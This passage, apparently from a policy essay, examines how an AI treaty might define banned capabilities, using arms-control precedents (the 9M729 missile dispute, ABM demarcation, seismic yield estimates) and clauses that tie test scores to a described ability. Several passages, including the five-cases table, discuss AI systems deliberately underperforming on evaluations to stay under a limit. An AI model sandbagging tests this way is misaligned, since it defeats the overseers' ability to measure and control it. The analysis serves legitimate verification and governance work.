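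The rule could also fail at the lower limit. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann writes that Russia's 9M723 ballistic missile can almost certainly fly more than 500 km, especially with a light nuclear warhead. Russia had originally tested it over a shorter distance, so the treaty allowed it.

These arguments were mostly about whether a lawful missile defeated the treaty's purpose. Both countries could observe the flights, so they hardly disputed them.

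### The dispute over the 9M729

The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher on land. The INF Treaty did not ban cruise missiles based on ships or aircraft, and it let a country test them from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018), the American intelligence chief alleged that Russia had exploited this exception. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, which looked like a lawful test of a naval missile, and then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

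The United States took years to reach this conclusion. American officials knew of cruise missile tests in 2008 but learned only during later tests that the missile was meant for use on land. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without making progress. Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until after the United States published its name in late 2017.

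Russia gave its fullest answer at a briefing in January 2019. According to TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, General Mikhail Matveyevsky put the missile's maximum range at 480 km, 10 km less than the older 9M728's, because the new missile had a heavier warhead and control system. He said the factory loaded only enough fuel for a flight the treaty allowed, and troops could not add any. He also said Russia had launched about 100 missiles from the test site between 2008 and 2014, and every surface-to-surface missile except the strategic ones had stayed below the treaty's limit.

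The American and Russian statements contradict each other. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, considered several ways to reconcile them. For example, the long flight might have started from another site, which he found unlikely. The general might also have left out naval missiles, but that would not account for the American claim that the missile was the 9M729 itself. Podvig wanted the United States to say outright that the Russian account of the tests was false, but did not expect it to. The United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests but never published the flight data.

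Much of Russia's defence concerned how far the missile had flown. Deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov had cited a test in September 2017, supposedly at maximum range, in which it covered less than 480 km. A record of short flights would have been a complete defence for a ballistic missile, but it was only evidence for a cruise missile, whose range under the treaty depended on how far it could fly. The claim about fuel was more relevant, but it raised the question of whether a missile's "standard design mode" would include the empty half of a large tank that the factory always half-fills.

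Hoffmann tried to settle the matter by calculation, using the dimensions that Russia had given. He estimated that the missile had room for 433 litres of fuel, which would weigh about 407 kg. Its engine would burn around 188 kg an hour at a cruising speed of 800 km/h. The range is therefore

(407 / 188) × 800 ≈ 1,730 km

or more than three times the limit. On the same figures, a 500 km flight needs about 118 kg of fuel, so Russia's claim would require a tank that used less than a third of the available space. Hoffmann had to guess the engine type and the size of the tank, but those guesses would have to be badly wrong to bring the range under 500 km. His method also casts doubt on the 9M728, which the United States never called a violation.

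In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a forbidden range, if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, who oversaw arms control at the State Department, said an inspection would not let them "confirm the distance that missile can travel". A demonstration has the same weakness as a low score on an AI test, because the party that wants a poor result controls the performance. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw.

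Better evidence came in 2025, six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian official who counted 23 launches of the 9M729 between August and October of that year. A military source said one missile flew more than 1,200 km. It hit a village more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a launch from anywhere inside Russia would have exceeded the treaty's limit. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but in a later Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, outside specialists examined photographs of debris and judged that it very probably came from a 9M729. Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, so the flight does not quite prove what the earlier version could do. Together with Hoffmann's calculation, though, it makes the American account much more likely than the Russian one.

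The wording based on ability was only partly responsible for this dispute. If Russia did fly the missile well over 500 km, a rule based on tested range could also have covered it, and Russia would still have denied the flight. The fuel rule added a disagreement about tanks and design, but it covered the missile even if it had never flown that far.

### "Capabilities to counter" a strategic missile

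The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 used both kinds of wording to strictly limit defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other. Each country feared that the other could attack without fear of retaliation if it had a nationwide defence, and would have responded to one by building more missiles. The treaty still allowed defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles.

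A country might have built a forbidden missile defence and called it an air defence system. To prevent this, the parties promised in Article VI(a) of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty not to give non-ABM systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and not to "test them in an ABM mode" (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

The promise about tests covered events the other side could watch for, and in 1978 the parties adopted an agreed statement on its meaning. The promise about capabilities had no such explanation, so it was unclear whether a system had the forbidden capability if it could stop one missile in a hundred, or only if it could stop an actual attack.

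This began to matter after the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, which protect a region or an army against such weapons. But no sharp physical boundary separates theatre missiles from intercontinental ones. A missile with a range of 3,500 km reaches a speed of about 5 km a second, and an intercontinental missile reaches about 7. A defence that works well against the slower missile might sometimes hit the faster one.

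As the Congressional Research Service (2000) explains in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States wanted assurance that its new systems were lawful even if they had some theoretical capability against strategic missiles. Russia wanted limits on those systems because it feared the United States might one day use them against Russian missiles. After almost four years of talks, the two countries, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed two agreed statements in September 1997.

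The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) replaced the vague phrase with three numbers. The parties would deem a system not to have the forbidden capability if, in tests:

- its interceptor flew no faster than 3 km a second
- its target flew no faster than 5 km a second
- the target's range was no more than 3,500 km

All three numbers describe what happened in testing. A State Department summary, *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement on ARM Treaty* (1997), refers to "maximum demonstrated velocities". A system that met the limits was lawful even if engineers calculated that it could hit a strategic missile, as long as nobody tested it against one. Russia had some reason to accept this for slow interceptors, since they can protect only a small area.

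The parties agreed on much less about faster interceptors, which were the main worry. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same limits to their test targets and banned interceptors based in space. But staying within those limits did not automatically make a faster system lawful, and each country would judge whether its own systems complied with Article VI. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had already decided that one of its faster systems, the Navy's Theater-Wide Defense, did comply. The numerical limits thus settled the easier cases, but the systems most likely to have the forbidden capability were still judged by the treaty's original phrase.

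The statements never took effect, for reasons that had little to do with their numerical limits. Both were to enter into force together with a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Many members of Congress did not want any country to take the Soviet Union's place, because they thought the treaty was obsolete and prevented the United States from defending its whole territory. Some also expected the new limits to hold back American programmes while officials argued with Russia about compliance.

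President Clinton said he would send the agreements to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a separate nuclear arms treaty. The parliament did so in April 2000, but by then his administration was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty, and he never submitted the agreements. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left it six months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

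The argument over the 9M729 depended on hidden facts, but in this one both governments could have known every detail of an American interceptor and still disagreed about whether it had "capabilities to counter" a strategic missile. An AI treaty that left "ability to automate research" undefined would invite the same kind of disagreement. The 1997 talks suggest that the parties would find numbers easiest to agree on for weak systems and hardest for the systems that worry them most.

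### One seismic reading and two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The treaty limited only test explosions, so a country could still build a more powerful warhead if it was willing to rely on a design it had not tested at full yield.

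Neither country could measure the other's yields directly, so each estimated them from the magnitude, or strength, of the seismic waves that distant seismometers recorded. Converting a magnitude into a yield requires a formula for the place where the explosion happened.

In a formula that the seismologist John Murphy published in 1981, an explosion of Y kilotons in hard or wet rock at the American test site in Nevada has a magnitude of

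m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

For the main Soviet testing area, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published this formula in 1992:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Suppose a seismologist records an explosion of magnitude 6.0. If it happened in Nevada, log₁₀ Y is (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.57, and the yield is about 370 kilotons. At Semipalatinsk, log₁₀ Y is (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.07, which gives about 117 kilotons.

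| Test site | Yield at magnitude 6.0 | Compared with the limit | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 370 kilotons | About 2.5 times as high | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 117 kilotons | About a fifth below | 6.08 |

The difference arises because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet explosions would therefore have found large violations where there were none.

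American officials knew they had to correct for this, but not by how much. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation, though he admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists thought the government's correction was too small, and in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed its method, which lowered its estimates. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit.

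Even with the right formula, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in estimated yield. At Semipalatinsk, a reading that is too high by 0.1 raises the estimate by 36%, so a lawful test of 120 kilotons would look like one of 163. Designers also could not predict yields exactly, so the two countries had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowance worked somewhat like a guard band, but it covered errors in the designer's prediction rather than the observer's measurement.

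The treaty could have limited magnitude instead. In February 1960 the United States had proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which would have worked like Clause A. Both sides could have read the magnitude from their instruments without converting it to a yield. But if the two formulas hold for such small explosions, the limit would have been about 11 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, and the two countries would have argued about fairness instead of measurement. A limit on yield treated them equally, but they spent years disputing what each reading meant.

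The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen the need for calibration. Under the original protocol, each country would describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two past explosions in each distinct testing area, so that the other could match known yields to its own seismic records. This data would have done most to resolve the dispute, but the countries were to exchange it only on ratification, which the United States put off partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit.

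In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk. They had agreed that each explosion would have a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet explosion registered a seismic magnitude of about 6.0, which fits that range under the formula for estimating yields at Semipalatinsk but would have meant 370 kilotons under the Nevada formula.

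A new protocol, signed in June 1990, kept the limit at 150 kilotons but changed how yield was measured. When a country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could send experts to bury a cable near the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the experts could calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing, without any assumption about rock thousands of kilometres away. They could also record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the host country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, experts could inspect the site and take rock samples.

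The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so American experts never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion. Parties to an AI treaty could avoid the same delay by running their tests on a few of each other's existing systems before ratification, when disagreeing about what a score means would not yet amount to accusing a party of breaking the treaty.

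## Clauses that use tests as evidence of an ability

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of an explosion, and seismic readings were only evidence of that yield. An AI treaty could treat test scores in the same way. It would ban a described ability, as Clause B does, and state how strongly a score on a named evaluation suite counts as evidence of that ability. Depending on the wording, a high score could be conclusive proof, require the accused state to disprove the ability, or only trigger an investigation.

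METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the twelve company policies it compares already combine descriptions of abilities with tests. States that distrust one another would also need rules about who must prove what, which a company hardly needs because it judges its own models.

### Presuming the ability from a score

One option is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from one fact until the affected party proves otherwise:

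> **Presumption clause.** If an AI system scores at least 50% on the official test in the Annex, the Parties shall presume that it has the ability described in Clause B, until the Party responsible for its developer proves that it does not.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar presumption, but it is based on training computation instead of a test score. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators evaluate these capabilities with suitable tools, including benchmarks, but presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). That is ten times the amount at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training.

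According to the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers wanted thresholds that strongly predict how general and capable a model is. They treated the number of operations as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. Computation also has the advantage that companies plan large training runs well ahead, so a developer can know before the model exists that the presumption will apply.

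The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its classification.

The Commission can still apply the duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations by designating it under criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest, and only for new reasons.

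A treaty should not copy the defence in Article 52, which lets a European developer concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it is harmless anyway. In a treaty that banned an ability, the same defence would let a state keep a forbidden system by promising that it was safe. The consequences of losing the argument also differ, since a European developer has to do more testing and reporting, while a developer under a ban would lose its system.

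A presumption is attractive in a treaty mainly because it changes what happens when the parties can't agree. Under Clause B alone, a state keeps its system while the parties argue about what it can do, whereas under a presumption clause, a system that has scored 50% stays forbidden during the argument. The accused state could ignore this, but the others could then point to a clear breach.

### Evidence that is never conclusive

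A weaker clause would tell the decision-makers to consider the score and leave the rest to their judgement:

> **Evidence clause.** The technical body shall consider an AI system's score on the evaluation suite in the Annex when deciding whether the system has the ability described in Clause B, but shall not treat any score as conclusive.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, now before the British Parliament, uses test scores as evidence of an ability. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. One of the bill's stated purposes is progress towards an international ban.

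ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a forbidden system by its abilities, as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody could safely test for that, so the bill also restricts four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A system has such a skill only if it can use it independently, with people doing little more than supplying resources or following its directions.

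Clause 13 requires the government to prescribe precautions against "material" improvements in these skills. An improvement is material if somebody with relevant expertise, given the available evidence, would consider it a meaningful increase. The government may also prescribe tests and thresholds, but reaching a threshold is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of a material improvement. A developer whose system reached the threshold can therefore call experts to testify that the improvement is trivial, and a prosecutor can try to prove a material improvement in a system that scored below it.

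The score can matter more than this wording suggests, because it can help trigger a presumption under clause 8. Once a prosecutor has shown that a developer's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecutor must also show that the developer was reckless, but breaking the prescribed precautions is enough for that if the breach is connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. The maximum penalty is life in prison. Given these presumptions, a developer's best chance of avoiding conviction may be to dispute the material improvement, for which the score is only evidence.

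An evidence clause suits a national court, which can hear both sides' experts and then decide. It would be less useful in a treaty. If American and Chinese experts disagree about what a score means, the clause doesn't settle the dispute, and the accused state keeps its system.

### When only a high score settles the matter

A high score is usually stronger evidence than a low one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe test results as lower bounds on what a system can do. A treaty could build this into its wording:

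> **One-way clause.** An AI system has the ability described in Clause B if it scores at least 56% on the evaluation suite in the Annex in any verified run within Clause B's limits. A lower score does not show that it lacks the ability.

Drink-driving laws work in the same way, because a driver under the alcohol limit can still be guilty.

The clause counts any verified run because a system that succeeds with better tools has the ability even if it failed without them. But more runs also give a system more chances to score high by luck. A system with a long-run success rate of 45% on similar tasks has about a 9% chance of solving at least 100 of 200 in one run, and about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs on fresh tasks. The clause therefore requires 56%, or 112 tasks, which is the top of the guard band calculated earlier. The same system has only about a 1% chance of reaching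 that score at least once in ten runs.

A high score proves the ability only if the test is at least as demanding as the ability, and most tests are much easier. A system that answers questions about viruses has some of the knowledge a weapon-maker needs, but it may still be unable to guide anyone through the work.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pairs each dangerous ability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. He proposes six pairs for companies that promise to take precautions, or delay a model, once the model has a dangerous ability.

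| Ability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the AI and some without |
| Raising a moderately funded state's weapons programme to the level of top experts in 2023 | Less experienced specialists attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
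| Raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Typical state hackers use the AI to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Security researchers use the AI, and evaluators measure how much faster they find flaws |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | A randomised trial compares the cost of changing a vote with that of traditional methods |
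| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The AI attempts tasks from real research jobs, and its developer checks whether progress has sped up since 2022–2024 |

These tests would take far longer than Clause A's suite, which takes a few days. Karnofsky would therefore use quicker tests first. A team can choose any easier task that a system would have to manage before it could pass the hardest test, and a system that fails the easier task will presumably fail the hardest test too. An easy test is therefore most informative when a system fails it, and a hard test when a system passes. But failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the system tried to pass, and a ban gives developers a reason to prevent it from trying.

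If a system passed the hardest test, Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it has the ability and act accordingly, because no better test would remain. He doesn't treat the pass as proof, since a system might pass in a controlled setting and still add little danger in the world. His approach is closer to a presumption than to the one-way clause. A treaty could adopt it by letting the developer rebut the result with evidence from real use.

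### Scores that only start an investigation

Test scores could also decide which systems inspectors examine, without deciding which ones are illegal:

> **Alert clause.** If an AI system scores at least 30% on the evaluation suite in the Annex, its developer shall stop training it and notify the technical body. The technical body shall decide within 60 days whether the system has the ability described in Clause B.

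Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a voluntary version of such a clause, which describes "critical capability levels" in words. A model reaches one of these levels if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Below each critical level is an alert threshold, set where a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Reaching this threshold leads to a closer examination and a response plan.

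Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework tied alert thresholds to a set of tests. The April 2026 version also allows expert assessments and other sources of information. For AI research capabilities, the company may consider how much AI has accelerated its own work, because it thinks outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does.

An alert has to be set low enough to leave time for the investigation. Suppose a treaty bans systems that can complete research projects lasting 160 working hours, and inspectors assess each developer every six months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 between assessments, so the alert should be set at 50 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, the factor is about ten and the alert should be set at 16 hours. Google DeepMind similarly reserves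 the right to test more often or adjust its alerts when progress speeds up.

A low alert threshold will also flag systems nowhere near the limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that three models in a row, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once every new model sets off the alert, it no longer helps inspectors choose which ones to examine. The parties could add alerts for narrower abilities that appear earlier, drawing on Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), but each alert would need its own tests.

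The company's framework is less strict than a treaty would have to be in another respect. Even when a model reaches the critical level for AI research, the framework requires deployment safeguards only before the company releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, so development can continue. Under a ban, training would have to stop during the investigation, because the system might otherwise pass the limit before the inspectors finished.

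### A list of tests that can change

All these clauses depend on an Annex that will age. The parties could let the technical body update it:

> **List clause**
> The Annex lists the tests that the Parties use to judge whether an AI system has the ability described in Clause B. The technical body may add, change or remove tests by a two-thirds vote. It may not change the description of the ability.

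This wording can be combined with any of the other clauses. It resembles the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states can amend more easily than the ban. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the computation threshold, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The British bill lets ministers prescribe new tests and add new precursor skills.

The live tests that Gupta and Reddie propose for American export controls would work similarly. They define AI weaponisation by intent or by a system's immediate ability to cause harm, regardless of how much computation went into it. Test results would change the hardware limits but not this definition. They acknowledge that developers could still optimise for the tests, and that a central testing body could favour those with the best access to it.

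### Five cases

The table applies four of the clauses to cases where the score does not match the ability. "Accusers" are the other parties to the treaty, or inspectors acting for them.

| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Presumption clause | One-way clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items: a system without the ability scores 60% | Banned | Lawful, since accusers can't prove the ability | Banned until its state disproves the ability | Banned |
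| Deliberate underperformance: a system with the ability scores 40% | Lawful | Banned if accusers prove the ability | Banned if accusers prove the ability | Banned if accusers prove the ability |
| Weak tools: a system with the ability scores 38% in the official test and 70% with better tools | Lawful | Banned if accusers prove the ability | Banned if accusers prove the ability | Banned once inspectors verify the 70% |
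| Incident: leaked records show a system completing month-long research projects, but nobody has tested it | Lawful until it scores 50% | Banned if accusers prove that the records are genuine | Banned if accusers prove that the records are genuine | Banned if accusers prove that the records are genuine |
| Aged suite: a system without the ability scores 85% on tasks that have become routine | Banned | Lawful, since accusers can't prove the ability | Banned until its state disproves the ability | Banned |
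| Who must prove what | Accusers prove the score | Accusers prove the ability | Accusers prove a score of 50%, and the accused state must then disprove the ability. Below 50%, accusers prove the ability | Accusers prove either a score of 56% or the ability. The accused state can't rebut the score |

Clause A gives the wrong answer in all five cases only because the table leaves out the cases where the score is right. In those cases, all the clauses agree and Clause A is the quickest to apply. The table makes Clause B look better than it is, because Clause B gives the right answer about a system that has the ability only "if accusers prove the ability". A government with a secret laboratory can make that very difficult.

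When test items have leaked, the presumption clause lets the accused state ask for a retest on new tasks. The one-way clause does not allow a retest, so it should count only runs on tasks the developer could not have seen.

None of the clauses makes deliberate underperformance easier to catch than Clause B does, because a system that holds its score down never triggers the presumption. Accusers would still need the right to train a copy of the system. The parties could also base a second presumption on training computation, as the AI Act does, because a system can't reduce the computation its developer has already used.

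The one-way clause helps most when the official test uses weak tools. Under Clause A, the official test result is decisive even when customers are getting better results every day. Under the presumption clause, the better result is only evidence, so the parties may argue about how much it proves. Under the one-way clause, they only have to settle whether the 70% run happened and stayed within Clause B's limits.

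In the incident case, Clause A gives no result if the developer deletes the system before anybody tests it. Many countries' drink-driving laws deal with a similar problem by making it an offence to refuse a breath test. A treaty could presume that a system has the ability if its developer refuses to let inspectors test it or destroys it after they ask to test it.

The case of the aged suite resembles Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the company's older set of hacking tests but completed none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. A treaty that banned any model that solved half of the older set would have banned Gemini 3 Pro, although the company found that it had not reached the critical level. A presumption clause would let the developer use the newer results as a defence. But as routine products began to pass the old test,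 each developer would have to make that defence separately until the technical body replaced the suite.

### A presumption that hardens into the definition

Officials can count operations or read a test score, but they can't measure an ability directly. Over time they may stop considering anything except the number, and developers will plan to stay just below the threshold. The AI Act already expects successful rebuttals to be exceptional. Gupta and Reddie write that in American policy "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective." An order by President Biden, for example, cited biological weapons and cyberattacks as its reasons but applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

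A presumption that nobody ever rebuts does not necessarily turn into Clause A. Every system scoring above 50% would be illegal in practice, but a system scoring below 50% could still be illegal if accusers proved that it had the ability. This is roughly how the one-way clause works. The presumption turns into Clause A only if the parties also stop investigating systems with low scores. To prevent this, the parties could require inspectors to examine several low-scoring systems in depth each year and publish their reasons. They could also let the presumption lapse every two years unless they confirm that the test still tracks the ability.

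This kind of clause is better at protecting the parties from dangerous systems with low scores than at protecting the developers of harmless systems with high scores. A developer that has to rebut the presumption must pay for the tests and wait for the result, and a small company that can't afford the tests or the delay may give up a lawful product.

### Proving that a system lacks an ability

If tests give only lower bounds, no number of failed tests proves that a system lacks an ability, because someone may later find a better prompt. No one could then rebut a presumption that the system has the ability, even if the treaty allowed rebuttal.

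The revised Clause B already limits cost, human guidance and further training, which is part of the answer. The accused state has to show only that the system can't do the work within those limits, not that it could never do it. The treaty could accept a rebuttal if inspectors chose the tools, trained a copy of the system up to the limit, and still saw it fail tasks that any system with the ability would manage. Nobody can try every prompt, even within the limits, but the parties could agree in advance on how much searching is enough.

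Such a rebuttal would be easy to make for a system built only to forecast the weather. It would be hardest for a general system close to the limit, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such cases may be common. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that the company strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that a risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, he says, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

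Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross. The example concerns risk, which also depends on what people do with a model, but evidence about an ability can leave the same gap. Whether a model was legal under a treaty would then depend on who had the burden of proof. Anthropic's models would have been illegal throughout those nine months if developers had to show that a system was below the limit, but legal if accusers had to show that it was above.

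The parties can decide who should carry the burden by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a system has the ability, F the harm from banning a harmless system and M the harm from allowing a dangerous one. A ban does less expected harm than permission when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If allowing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as banning a harmless one, the system should be banned whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. That supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which gives no reason to favour either side. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will want the burden on the accusers, so negotiating over the burden of proof would reopen the argument about the size of the danger.

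The accused developer should not be the only source of evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked certain abilities, because its old policy would have required it to pause if they had them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes this incentive as one of the company's reasons for changing the policy. A state that stood to lose its best system would be under much more pressure.

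### Moving the line by changing the tests

A technical body that can rewrite the tests might also change what the treaty forbids. It could adopt easier tasks to bring a rival's product under the ban, or harder ones to exempt a powerful member's product. The states that ratified the treaty would then be bound by a limit they had never agreed to.

Companies' policies show how hard such changes can be for outsiders to follow. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework. The company may have improved its measurement, and it kept its safeguards as a precaution. But the two results don't show whether the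 outcome differed because the newer model was less dangerous or because the standard had changed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the latest version an improvement overall but says that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a sensible update when a company doesn't publish what it changed and why.

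A treaty can avoid the worst of this by not letting the technical body change the description of the ability. The body would also have to publish its reasons for each new test, and states could have time to object. The AI Act gives the European Parliament and the member states three months to block the Commission's changes. The British bill requires Parliament to approve any new precursor skill. Ministers must also explain to Parliament why their precautions are adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

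The level of consent needed to change a test should depend on the legal effect of its scores. Under the evidence clause, a new test only adds information, so the technical body could adopt one quickly. Under the presumption clause, a new test changes who bears the burden of proof. Under the one-way clause, it can immediately make a lawful system illegal, so states would reasonably want a vote. A slow vote would do less damage than under Clause A, because accusers could still prove the ability by other means in the meantime.

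The technical body could also check each new test against reference systems whose abilities the parties have already agreed on. If a lawful reference system reached the new cut-off, the test would be too strict. Finding out whether a test was too lenient would be much harder, because it would require a system with the forbidden ability, which the treaty would not allow anybody to build.
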